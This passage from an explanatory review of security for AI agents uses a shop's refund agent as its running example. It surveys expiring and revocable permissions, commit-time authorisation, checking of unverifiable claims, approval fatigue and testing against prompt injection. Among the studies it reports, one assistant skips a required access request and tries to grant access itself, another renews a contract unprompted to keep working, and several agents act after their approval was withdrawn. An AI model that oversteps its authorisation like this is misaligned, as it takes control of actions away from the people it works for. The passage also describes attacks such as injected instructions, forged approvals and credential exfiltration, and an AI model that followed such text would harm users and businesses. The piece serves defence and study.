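A shorter time limit would give the newsletter program less time to use the bookkeeper's authorisation, but the program could still call while the authorisation was valid. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend tying each authorisation to the caller and checking it for every tool. The shop's payment log would then also show which program requested each refund.

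### Narrower approvals and task limits

The shop can reduce what a stored approval covers, how long it lasts, or both. Zhang and colleagues compared these options in AgentDojo, using the same history of ordinary tasks and the same attacks for each. Stored approvals clearly affected four of the six models they tested. The table shows the range of attack success rates for those four.

| What a stored approval covers | Attack success rate |
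|---|---|
| Any use of the tool | 11.4–35.1% |
| A limited group, such as one email domain | 1.6–11.6% |
| One exact recipient, account or file | 1.2–3.9% |
| Only the current task | 0% |

The other two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 5, rarely attempted the harmful action, so a stored approval had few chances to permit it.

Exact matching doesn't remove the risk, because the same action can have a different effect later. For example, an approval to run a particular script still matches after someone has rewritten the script. Ending each approval when its task ended stopped every attack in this test, but no other result was possible, because the harmful action never belonged to the current task. This rule also makes the user approve the same routine action again in every task.

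### Revocation when a subtask ends

Even a permission that expires at the end of a task can last longer than necessary. A coding agent, for example, may need access to a second file for only ten minutes of a two-hour job. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title phrase for permissions that outlast their purpose, and presents PORTICO, a system that removes them.

The developer first writes a contract for the task. It lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what it may never touch, and which events end a temporary permission. In the main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and then carry it over to a second:

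1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests.
2. It requests access to the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues a temporary capability for that file, called a handle.
3. The agent reads and edits the second file.
4. The tests pass. PORTICO withdraws the handle and removes it from the agent's list of available actions.
5. If the agent tries to use the old handle, PORTICO refuses. The agent still remembers the file's name, but the name gives it no access.

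Only a trusted event can end or renew the permission. The tests count as trusted events because PORTICO starts them itself, and an authenticated decision by a person also counts. The model can't change the permission by writing that it has finished or needs more time, so an attacker can't extend a permission by misleading the model.

For comparison, Santos-Grueiro ran a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. In one test, both versions completed all ten runs. When the agent later tried to read the temporary file again, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In six further cases that involved writing to a file, there were no late writes with PORTICO and six without revocation. These tests confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they are too small and artificial to show how much harm it would prevent.

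PORTICO reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. In one set of coding tasks, the agent finished 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permitted actions. In another set, using real software projects, it finished 31 of 42, compared with all 42 under the version without revocation. Some contracts ended a permission too early, some gave the agent no way to renew it, and sometimes the model didn't request renewal. The shop would have the same problem if it withdrew access to Ana's order as soon as the refund went out, because she might then ask when the money would arrive.

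Temporary grants still worked much better than a small fixed set of permissions. In the first set of tasks, the success rate was 87% with temporary grants and 21% when PORTICO allowed only the permissions the agent had at the start.

### Changes that should suspend a permission

Shops also grant standing permissions, such as allowing the agent to refund up to €30 without asking. No single task ends these, but they can become outdated when the agent or its situation changes. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, call the question of whether an old permission remains valid "authorization continuity". They identify six kinds of change that should prompt a review:

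| What changes | Example in the shop | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The shop switches to a new model. | Test the agent again. |
| Tools | The refund tool gains an option to pay a different card. | Work out afresh what the permission allows. |
| Delegation | The agent hands part of the job to a second agent. | Give the second agent only what its part needs. |
| Task or stage | The agent moves from answering a question to paying money. | Use separate permissions for each stage. |
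| Trusted information | The agent saves Ana's claim in its notes. | Record the source and review it before a major action. |
| Safeguards | Someone turns off the warehouse check. | Stop until a person with authority restores it. |

Their model attaches two limits to each permission. One is a list of the changes it may survive. If anything else changes, the software suspends the permission, even if the next action would be small. The other is a fixed ceiling, B, on what the agent may ever do under that permission. Below the ceiling, the active permission can shrink at any time, but it can grow only when specified evidence supports this. If the system proposes a set of permitted actions P′ at some moment, the agent receives

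P = P′ ∩ B

so no proposal can take it above the ceiling. After a month without complaints, for example, the shop might raise the agent's unsupervised limit from €30 to €50 under a ceiling of €100. It shouldn't let a good record raise the ceiling itself. A good record shows that the agent is competent at ordinary work, not that it would resist a determined liar, and the agent often produces much of the evidence about its own performance.

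Each permission can also have a budget, which limits the number of protected actions rather than how long the permission lasts. A shop can set both a budget and a deadline, but a budget of one refund suits Ana's complaint better than a deadline, because an agent can pay many refunds in an hour.

Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent can't exceed the ceiling if the guard checks every action, correctly identifies its effects and is out of the agent's reach. They report no experiments, so nobody yet knows how often these changes occur in practice or how often harmless ones would interrupt work. Suspending a permission after every change would be the safest policy, but the agent's notes may change several times an hour.

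### Checking again when the action takes effect

A permission can become invalid after an agent decides to act but before it does. Suppose an employee approves Ana's refund at 10:00. At 10:05, the warehouse finds a brick in the returned box and the employee withdraws the approval. If the agent checks the approval at 10:01 but sends the payment at 10:06, the check is too early to catch the withdrawal.

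In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, which checks the approval in the same operation that makes the action final. In the shop, the payment system would confirm that:

- the approval is still valid
- the facts behind it haven't changed
- any earlier steps it depends on are complete
- it covers this exact order and amount
- nobody has cancelled the task

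The same approval has to be both still valid and based on the current facts. Suppose one employee approves a refund while the order record says "returned". The warehouse changes the record to "returned, parts missing", and a second employee approves a refund based on the new record but then withdraws the approval. The first approval is still valid, and the second matches the current record. A check that tested these two conditions separately would allow the refund, although no valid approval covers the order in its present state.

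When approvals and payments are in separate systems, the approval system can issue a single-use reservation that soon expires. The payment system uses up the reservation as it makes the payment, so any second attempt fails, including an accidental repeat of the same call by the agent.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice a withdrawn approval on their own. Without an alert, all five models usually completed the tasks without valid authority, even when they could have checked and found the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all of these actions by the GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. The shop should therefore tell its agent when an approval changes, but it can't rely on the notice arriving before the agent acts.

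The check in the final system doesn't depend on that timing. In one test, three models fixed software bugs and tried to publish the results after someone had withdrawn permission. A system that checked only whether the files had changed published the results in all twelve cases. The protected system published none, and in eleven cases the agent then published to a test site for which it had separate permission. The check typically added less than a millisecond. It covers only the facts that the policy lists and only actions that pass through the protected system.

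### An expiry rule for refunds

The shop could combine these limits in one expiry rule:

**Permission to refund an order ends when the payment system has paid one refund, when an employee closes the complaint, or 24 hours after the return scan, whichever comes first. Only an employee can renew it.**

The time limit starts at the scan because a parcel may spend several days in the post, and a limit that started with Ana's first email could expire before a legitimate refund was due. The rule also stops the agent from paying her again when she claims that the first refund never arrived, even if the shop forgot to write an order rule.

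A time limit does not protect against a change that happens while the permission is still valid. Suppose the warehouse scans the machine at 9:00, and at noon Ana's bank reverses her original card payment, returning her €180, because she has complained to the bank as well. At 14:00 the complaint is still open, the payment system has paid no refund, and the permission has not expired, so the agent can pay her another €180. A shorter limit would make this less likely but would also interrupt more legitimate refunds. To prevent it reliably, the shop has to list "the original payment still stands" among the facts the approval depends on and have the payment system check it at the moment of payment.

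## Checking claims and asking a person

A payment system can check only facts that some system records. Suppose Ana still has the coffee machine and writes that the shop's manager agreed by phone to refund her without a return, because the courier won't carry a machine with a damaged cable. The manager may well have said this, but the warehouse data, order record and payment log would look the same if Ana had made it up.

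Refusing every refund that a customer says the manager approved would sometimes break a promise the manager made, but accepting every such claim would let customers approve their own refunds. The task policy for Ana's complaint refers the case to an employee, who must then also work out whether the manager approved the refund.

### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem about claims an agent can't check also applies to the manager's approval. The agent has the same information whether the manager agreed or Ana invented the call, so it pays with the same probability, q, in both cases. It therefore carries out the attack with probability q and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − q.

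With 100 genuine approvals and 100 invented ones, the shop could expect these results:

| q | Invented approvals paid | Genuine approvals refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

A more suspicious model or a stricter prompt changes q, but every row still adds up to 100. An agent that always makes the same decision given the same information will be wrong in one of the two states.

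The shop may still prefer one row to another, because true and false claims aren't equally common. If 98 of every 100 such emails are true, paying them all costs the shop €360 in two fraudulent refunds, while refusing them all wrongs 98 customers.

The proof assumes that an attacker can make an invented approval look exactly like a genuine one by changing only what attackers control. An independent check can prevent this. Suppose managers enter every exception in an approval log that nobody else can write to, and the agent checks the log before it pays. The agent can then pay with probability 1 if the log has an entry for order 5512 and probability 0 if it doesn't, which eliminates both errors.

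An imperfect check still helps. If managers forget to log 3% of their approvals, and 1% of false claims match a log entry, the agent refuses 3% of genuine requests and pays 1% of false ones. The two error rates add up to 0.04 instead of 1.

The argument applies to people as well as models. An employee who sees only Ana's email and the order record has the same information as the agent, so that employee can't tell the two states apart either. Asking the manager resolves the question, because the manager remembers whether the call took place.

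### Authenticating the sender

If the shop accepts approvals only from a manager's logged-in account, a forged note inside Ana's email has no effect. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) extends this idea to the agent's whole workflow. Software signs each instruction together with its policy and a link to the instruction it came from, so any later change invalidates the signature. A tool can also require an attestation before it runs, which is cryptographic proof that an earlier step, such as "approval granted", took place. This would block the forged user messages that worked so well on the email assistant.

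A signature on Ana's own email would prove only that Ana wrote it. Confirming someone's identity also doesn't establish their authority. In a test case from *Beyond Detection* (2026), the staff directory confirms that a contact named Maya Chen belongs to the organisation, but the assignment record lists a different team as responsible for the unit in question. Similarly, the shop should reject a refund approval from the person who writes its newsletter, even if that person really sent it.

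### Looking the claim up

A system of record is the database the shop treats as authoritative for a particular fact, such as the warehouse's database for returns. The agent has to compare the record with the exact claim, not just find a record on the same subject. In another case from *Beyond Detection*, a genuine contact who is responsible for the unit presents an application as finally approved, but the approval record shows that only the preliminary review is complete. An agent that searched for "approval" and stopped at the first result would wrongly accept the application as finally approved, as the contact wanted.

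*AGATE* (2026) tests a similar weakness with a refund workflow. The agent is allowed to process two orders if a standing authorisation exists, and must otherwise ask for confirmation. The attacker supplies text claiming that the authorisation exists. The attack succeeds if the agent treats this claim as the authorisation and requests the refunds. A guard outside the model can refuse the call because no authorisation is on file.

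An unverified claim can also come to look like a fact inside the shop's own software. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) gave monitoring models another agent's proposed action, along with a note that it was authorised. In some notes, this claim was labelled "unverified" and attributed to another agent. Other notes left out both the label and the attribution, which raised approval of risky actions from 5% to 60% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% with Qwen2.5-14B. Some other models approved most of the risky actions even with the label.

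The label can be lost without an attacker. When Hu had five models compress such notes for storage in memory, they lost its meaning in 36% to 90% of cases. After both a summariser and a memory compressor processed the notes, three monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions. Telling monitors to reject unverified authorisations left some models exposed and made others refuse legitimate requests. Hu therefore recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the claim. In the shop, a field such as "return: claimed by customer, not scanned" would stay with Ana's case, and the guard could read it without interpreting a summary. Most of the models were small, so larger ones may lose the label less often.

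### Confirming through a second channel

If the approval log has no entry, the shop can contact the manager through a route Ana doesn't control, such as the staff app or a phone number already on file. A number from Ana's email wouldn't be safe to use, because a friend of hers might answer it. An attacker would then have to control both channels, although someone who had taken over the manager's phone could still succeed.

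When an agent asks a manager to confirm an earlier approval, the question should state the specific claim: "Did you agree on Tuesday to refund €180 on order 5512 without a return?" The manager can answer that from memory. If the agent asks "May we refund Ana?", it is requesting a new decision, and a busy manager may assume that somebody has already checked the facts.

The reply must also come from a person. For high-risk requests, Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* recommends a confirmation that the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check. If the agent can press the approve button itself, a recorded approval isn't evidence that a person approved the request.

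### What the approver must see

Asking a person also fails when the approval request leaves out the reason the action is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor, an approved recipient, and neither the file name nor the recipient reveals that the file contains raw rows.

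They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them on harmful requests, with one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
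| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last prompt quoted the user's restriction, named the exact file and recipient, and stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, with links to the events that showed this. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form. Whether organising them helped further is uncertain. After adjustment, the last prompt did 7.9 percentage points better than the full log, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

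For Ana's refund, the manager might see this:

- **Action:** refund €180 to the card used for the purchase.
- **Target:** order 5512, bought by Ana.
- **Data:** one email to Ana confirming the refund, with no other customer's details.
- **Reason:** Ana says you agreed by phone on Tuesday. The approval log has no entry, and the warehouse has no return scan.
- **If this is wrong:** the shop can't count on getting the money back.

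The shop's software should fill in these fields from the proposed call and the databases. If the agent wrote them after believing Ana, her claim would appear in the prompt as a fact. The last line is included because *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone.

### Separating the proposal from the execution

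An approval protects the shop only if the action that runs is the one the person approved. The usual design lets the model draft an action but gives it no means of carrying it out. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* calls this the propose-commit split. In the shop it could work as follows:

1. The agent writes a proposal to refund €180 on order 5512. It holds no credential for the payment system.
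2. The guard checks the proposal against the task policy. If the proposal fails, the guard returns it with a reason, and nothing runs.
3. If the policy requires approval, the manager sees the proposal and approves that one record, for a limited time.
4. A separate payment service reads the order, amount and card from the approved record, not from anything the agent writes afterwards. It checks that the approval is still valid and pays once.
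5. The service logs the request, the evidence, the approval and the result together.

The approval should cover only one request, because the manager's reasons apply to this machine and this phone call. Stored approvals that cover more let later attacks through without asking for confirmation. Biometric Update adds that after a lost connection, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request, while any changed detail needs a new confirmation.

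The same article explains why the agent shouldn't hold the credential. In a test, someone told an assistant that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. The assistant was supposed to file an access request, but it skipped that step and tried to grant the access itself. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that an approval gate written into a prompt is not equivalent to one that software enforces outside the model.

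The design comes from the management of computer networks, where engineers already test a change before they apply it. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed that field in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* and found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that make changes. Hossain and colleagues ran a small direct test. With an enforced gate, two agents carried out 6 and 7 harmful actions in 120 attacks each, compared with 52 and 58 without it. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks with the gate in place.

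Their gate returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. In the test it blocked the unknown cases too, but Hossain and colleagues suggest sending them to a person and stating what evidence is missing. That suits the shop, because software can refuse a refund above the purchase price by itself, while the manager looks into the phone call that no system recorded.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) applies the same separation to business decisions. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. Even if the supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, renewing the subscription signs a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do, so OpenAI would have the agent escalate it. The guidance also says that untrusted content must never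 authorise a consequential action by itself. A second model may advise on doubtful cases, but it should not be the only protection against an effect that must never happen automatically.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Most of the prompts are probably harmless, so the 97% alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

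Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed.

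The testers had no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the automated check. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The check is also better suited to this case than to the shop, because a command that deletes a database looks dangerous. In the shop, it would have to catch a false approval that looks like a real one.

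People who set rules in advance may still have to answer many approval prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day in a user's life. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, and seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these out-of-task actions. Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 out-of-task actions that the rules sent back to them. Some may have wanted the extra help, since all 31 people in that group who saw a request to phone the airport approved it. But 17 of the 23 who saw a request to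 read private messages also approved it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they couldn't inspect or control. A person may also trust the agent too much to question it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed a compromised agent deceiving them, and that warnings worked best when they interrupted people and were easy to check.

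### Five requests to the support agent

The shop should therefore ask rarely, and ask someone who knows the answer. A simple calculation helps to decide when. Let f be the share of such claims that are false, d the share of false claims the check catches, L the loss from one false claim, r the share of that loss the shop can recover, and c the cost of checking. A check pays for itself if

f × d × (1 − r) × L > c

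Suppose 2% of claims about the manager's approval are false, the money is unrecoverable, and a two-minute check costs €1. If the manager catches 90% of the false claims, each check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × €180 = €3.24. If an employee clicked through prompts and caught 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, each check would prevent an average loss of €0.49, which is less than it costs. The share of false claims, f, can also rise once customers learn that a claim works.

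OpenAI similarly asks companies to consider which effects an agent can complete without another decision, and how hard those effects are to reverse. On that basis, the shop could treat five requests like this:

| Request | Harm if the claim is false | Can the shop undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana wants an €8 voucher for a late parcel. | €8 | Yes, until she spends it | Act, within a yearly limit per customer |
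| Ana says the warehouse has her machine. | €180 | Not reliably | Look up the return scan, and pay only if there is one |
| Ana says the manager approved a refund without a return. | €180 | Not reliably | Look in the approval log, and ask the manager if it has no entry |
| An email from Ana's address asks to send her new €400 mixer elsewhere. | €400 | Only before dispatch | Ask Ana, using the phone number on file |
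| Ana asks for Ben's home address. | Possible danger to Ben | No | Refuse |

OpenAI recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. The guard's yearly limit can be that check for the voucher, so no person has to approve it. Nobody needs to investigate Ana's story in the last request, because Ben can give her his address himself.

### How far verification can reduce the trade-off

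Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that signatures, questions to the user and external records each settle some claims, but they expect the trade-off to last because attackers can keep inventing new situations and each method covers only some of them. An email might say that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Checking that could take longer than the decision allows, so the time available for checking matters as well as the method. If no set of checks the agent could use can tell two particular states apart, the proof applies whichever set it uses.

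Rajagopalan and Rao expect far more from verification. They argue that their system's guarantees hold however skilled the attacker is, because violating them requires breaking the cryptography. They report that the system detected every attack in a test covering six categories, with no false alarms. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the system uses.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different questions. Cryptography can prove who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record was true when it was issued. For example, a warehouse scan can have a valid signature even if the box was empty, and so can an approval from a manager who was deceived.

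The trade-off is therefore smaller when the decisive facts reach a record that attackers can't influence. The shop can arrange this for most of its refunds because it handles only a few kinds of request, owns the warehouse data, and can require managers to log their promises. A general assistant that answers strangers' emails on any subject has no fixed list of facts to record, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's expectation is more convincing there.

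## Testing a defended agent

The shop's guard can now check most claims against records, but it can still refund Ana while she has the coffee machine, or refuse her refund after she has sent it back. A test made up only of attacks measures only the first error, so a guard that refused every call would get a perfect score.

*The Price of Safety* (2026) reports that most papers on defences for an agent's memory give only the attack success rate. It cites an AgentDojo result in which a detector's false alarms cut the share of tasks GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%, with no attacker present. The shop needs all three of the measurements that Li and colleagues made separately for *AgentDyn*: utility without attacks, utility under attack, and the attack success rate.

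### Matched pairs

A matched pair places the same tool call in two contexts, one where it is right and one where it is wrong. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 50 scenarios on this principle in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. Each scenario fixes one operation and its arguments and supplies four sets of evidence about permission, two that allow the operation and two that forbid it. For example, a refund may be allowed under an active delegation but forbidden once someone has revoked that delegation.

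Three people with security experience independently labelled the 200 contexts and agreed on 186. A guard that always approves, or always refuses, would get half of them wrong. Two of the eight guards tested on 160 of the contexts made no mistakes. Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content, allowed all 80 lawful operations and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

The shop could start with five pairs:

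| Element | Call that stays the same | Right if | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Refund €180 on order 5512 without a return | The approval log has the manager's entry | The log has no entry |
| Data | Email Ana the delivery address on order 5530 | The order record names Ana as the buyer | It names Ben |
| Recipient | Send Ana's details to a new address for the courier's claims desk | The courier has confirmed the address through a known contact | The courier says the address isn't theirs |
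| Time | Refund €180 on order 5512 | The warehouse has scanned the machine in | The warehouse has no scan |
| Purpose | Refund €30 on order 5498 | The employee asked the agent to settle complaints | The employee asked for a summary of them |

Both halves of a pair should use the same email from the customer or outsider, so that an agent can't pass both by believing every email or by believing none. In both halves of the "time" pair, for example, Ana writes that the warehouse has her machine. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email pairs differ in the email itself, so they test whether a classifier detects a false claim rather than whether a guard checks it.

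If the guard fails a pair whose two halves have the same records, the shop needs another record or has to ask a person.

Siu and colleagues found a plausible honest reason for every attack task they examined, so each task can be paired with a legitimate version. For example, changing the payee of a recurring payment is an attack in AgentDojo, but it is routine after a landlord changes bank details. *Trust No Tool* (2026) starts with a harmful case and creates a safe twin by restoring the missing review or safeguard, while keeping the task and the general course of the interaction. Reviewers then check each pair for clues that reveal which case is harmful. If all the shop's fraudulent emails contained spelling mistakes, a guard could pass the test by looking for those.

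### Changing one element at a time

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) shows why a pair should differ in only one respect. It examines guards that look for outside text influencing an agent's action. In the main example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. In one version the user gives Alice's account number, and in another the agent has to look it up with a banking tool. The user has authorised the same transfer in both. In a third version the money goes to Mallory, which the user has not authorised.

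In all 24 such cases, the authorised action looked more like an attack when the needed value came from a tool result instead of the user's request. On average, this harmless change moved the score more than making the action unauthorised did. An ordinary comparison between attacks and harmless tasks would have hidden the problem, because the source of the value and the authorisation would have changed together.

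One of the guards, AttriGuard, blocked 36.3% of the unauthorised actions and 47.1% of the authorised ones. The difference could be due to chance, so the test gives no evidence that AttriGuard distinguished between authorised and unauthorised actions.

Some pairs should run across several sessions. Siu and colleagues point out that tests that reset the agent between tasks can't detect data leaking from one task to the next. The shop should sometimes have the agent handle Ben's complaint on Monday and Ana's on Tuesday, without clearing its notes in between.

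### Judging by what changed

A test should compare the state of the system before and after each task, because the agent's closing message is poor evidence of what happened. Yao, Liu and colleagues (*Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts*, 2026) found this with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that works with files, tools and persistent memory. In one case, the user asked for a readability check on a blog post. The agent ran a tampered style checker and returned a plausible summary, but the checker had also copied three credentials into a hidden part of the report.

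*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a way to score this without a second model's opinion. For each task, the test lists the set A of changes that the user has authorised. Software extracts the set W of changes the agent made, replays them from the starting state to see whether the agent met the goal, and computes

unauthorised changes = W \ A

which means everything in W that is not in A. Eleven models each attempted 201 office tasks with no attacker. They met the goal in 89.2% of runs, but 12.8% of those successful runs also included an unauthorised change. Many of these came from ambiguous requests, where the test counted any change as a violation unless the agent asked a question first. On clear requests, the figure was 4.1%. The shop should therefore measure how often its agent goes wrong without an attacker, or it will count ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

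The checker also needs testing. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, studied a coding agent that had to upload status reports without including secrets. Their fixed checker missed three disclosures. A stricter rule that required an exact report format blocked both attacks in a small test, but also rejected two harmless reports that were formatted differently. After the researchers made the rule ignore those differences, it accepted both harmless reports and still blocked both attacks.

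*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates attacks automatically, uses two further checks. It rejects a case if the harmful result already exists before the agent starts, such as when the attack is meant to delete a file that was never there. It also rejects a case if the agent would never encounter the attack during the task. Otherwise, in the shop, an attack email that the agent never opens would count as a success for the guard.

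A yes-or-no test result can also hide how much harm an attack did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) notes that a yes-or-no score doesn't distinguish an irreversible deletion from a leak of data to outsiders. The shop should record the amount lost and whether it can recover the money or data.

### An attacker who adapts

Fixed attacks become easy to resist as models improve. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so any defence tested against it on that model would have scored well. When the attacks could adapt to the defence, they succeeded more often against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed version.

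The size of this effect is harder to establish. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of up to 50.0% against defences that had done well against fixed attacks, including PIGuard and Meta-SecAlign. But the researchers tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 they had selected as vulnerable, so part of the increase comes from the selection.

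To test its guard, the shop can give an attacking model a copy of the system with a dummy payment account. The attacker should receive the outcome of each attempt, including any reason the guard gives for refusing, and then revise its email. It should first be tested on the agent without the guard, because if it fails there too, its failure against the guard is little evidence that the guard works. Dhouib and colleagues had this problem when they tried an adaptive attack on their own and other defences. In most configurations, the search never found a successful attack to learn from, and they declined to report this as evidence of robustness.

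Some controls hold up under long attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations meant to protect secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits secrets that the software knows in advance, but it wouldn't detect a refund issued a day too early.

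### What existing tests found

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested assistants that plan a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package by talking to a provider's agent. The provider's agent asks for private data or suggests harmful actions, always with a plausible reason. For GPT-5, privacy violations reached 88% on travel planning, and security breaches reached 60% across all three tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 allowed only 10.7% of the security attacks but 72.9% of the privacy attacks, so a good result on one kind of attack doesn't predict a good result on the other.

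In one conversation, the user asked the assistant to evaluate their sports insurance and suggest improvements. The provider's agent said the existing policy duplicated a new package, and the assistant cancelled the existing policy. The assistant had permission to cancel policies but never checked that the new package covered the same sports.

ConVerse measured the assistants' planning only during attacks. It contains no matched set of legitimate questions from providers, so it can't measure how often a more cautious assistant would refuse to answer them. For some data, it defines an acceptable general answer. For example, an assistant may say that the family needs a guest room, but not who visits, how often, or from where.

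*AutoRedClaw* tests twelve attack strategies in a fixed set of 330 cases. One of them, boundary confusion, is close to contextual confusion. The attacker exploits an ambiguity between accounts, folders or workspaces so that the agent performs a legitimate operation under the wrong identity or on the wrong resource. The overall success rates combine all twelve strategies. Attempts to plant malicious instructions in an agent's lasting files succeeded 65.7% of the time on OpenClaw and 13.0% on SeClaw, a more security-focused agent. SeClaw also completed fewer of the users' tasks, 52.8% compared with OpenClaw's 78.5%.

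Li and colleagues built the set from attacks that had already succeeded in a trial run on OpenClaw, so these rates don't estimate how often a new attack would work. The set is still useful for comparing agents. It also shows how outdated older tests are, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both allowed no more than 1% of the attacks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

The OpenClaw study by Yao and colleagues tests agents on 42 ordinary requests in workspaces that an attacker has altered. It grades attack success and task completion from 0 to 1. On privacy leaks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.58 for attack success and 0.69 for task completion, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.96 on both. The average attack score across all models and risks rose from 0.65 to 0.75 over five rounds of refinement. Scores also depended on the method of judging, with the average attack score for unauthorised operations at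 0.63 using a language model and 0.80 using a conventional program.

*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on eight agent designs that used the same model but different surrounding software. Authorisation confusion had a break rate of 0.54, second only to attacks that run up the user's costs. The average break rate across all attacks ranged from 0.29 for LangGraph to 0.51 for AutoGPT, so the surrounding software matters a good deal. The exact rates deserve caution because the paper's results are inconsistent. It labels all eight designs as exposed to direct prompt injection, which by its definition means a break in at least 30% of runs, but reports an average rate below 20% for that attack.

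Few of these tests can detect a guard that blocks too much:

| Test | Attacks or forbidden cases | Legitimate look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| ConVerse | 864 | None, but acceptable general answers for some data |
| AutoRedClaw's fixed set | 330 | None |
| OpenClaw study | 42 | None |
| AgentFence | 14 kinds, on eight designs | None |
| Jing and colleagues | 100 | 100 |
| Ahad and colleagues | 24 | 24 |

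### An invented comparison of two guards

In this invented example, the shop's agent handles 10,000 tasks a month, of which 10 are attacks. A strict guard lets through 5% of attacks and blocks 24% of legitimate tasks, while a lenient guard lets through 20% and blocks 4%.

| Expected each month | Strict guard | Lenient guard |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.5 | 2 |
| Legitimate tasks blocked | 2,398 | 400 |

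The strict guard prevents 1.5 more attacks than the lenient one but blocks 1,998 more legitimate tasks, or 1,332 per extra attack prevented. If an employee can deal with a blocked task for €1, the strict guard is worth using only when an average attack costs more than €1,332. A fraudulent refund of €180 costs much less than that, but a leak of every customer's address might cost more. The shop could use the strict guard for bulk access to customer records and the lenient one for refunds.

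The answer depends heavily on the number of attacks. If 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks were attacks, the strict guard would block only 12 more legitimate tasks for each extra attack it prevented, and would easily save more money than it cost on refunds. Persistence also matters, because an attacker with ten independent attempts would have a 40% chance of getting past the strict guard at least once and an 89% chance of getting past the lenient one.

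### No successes in 50 attempts

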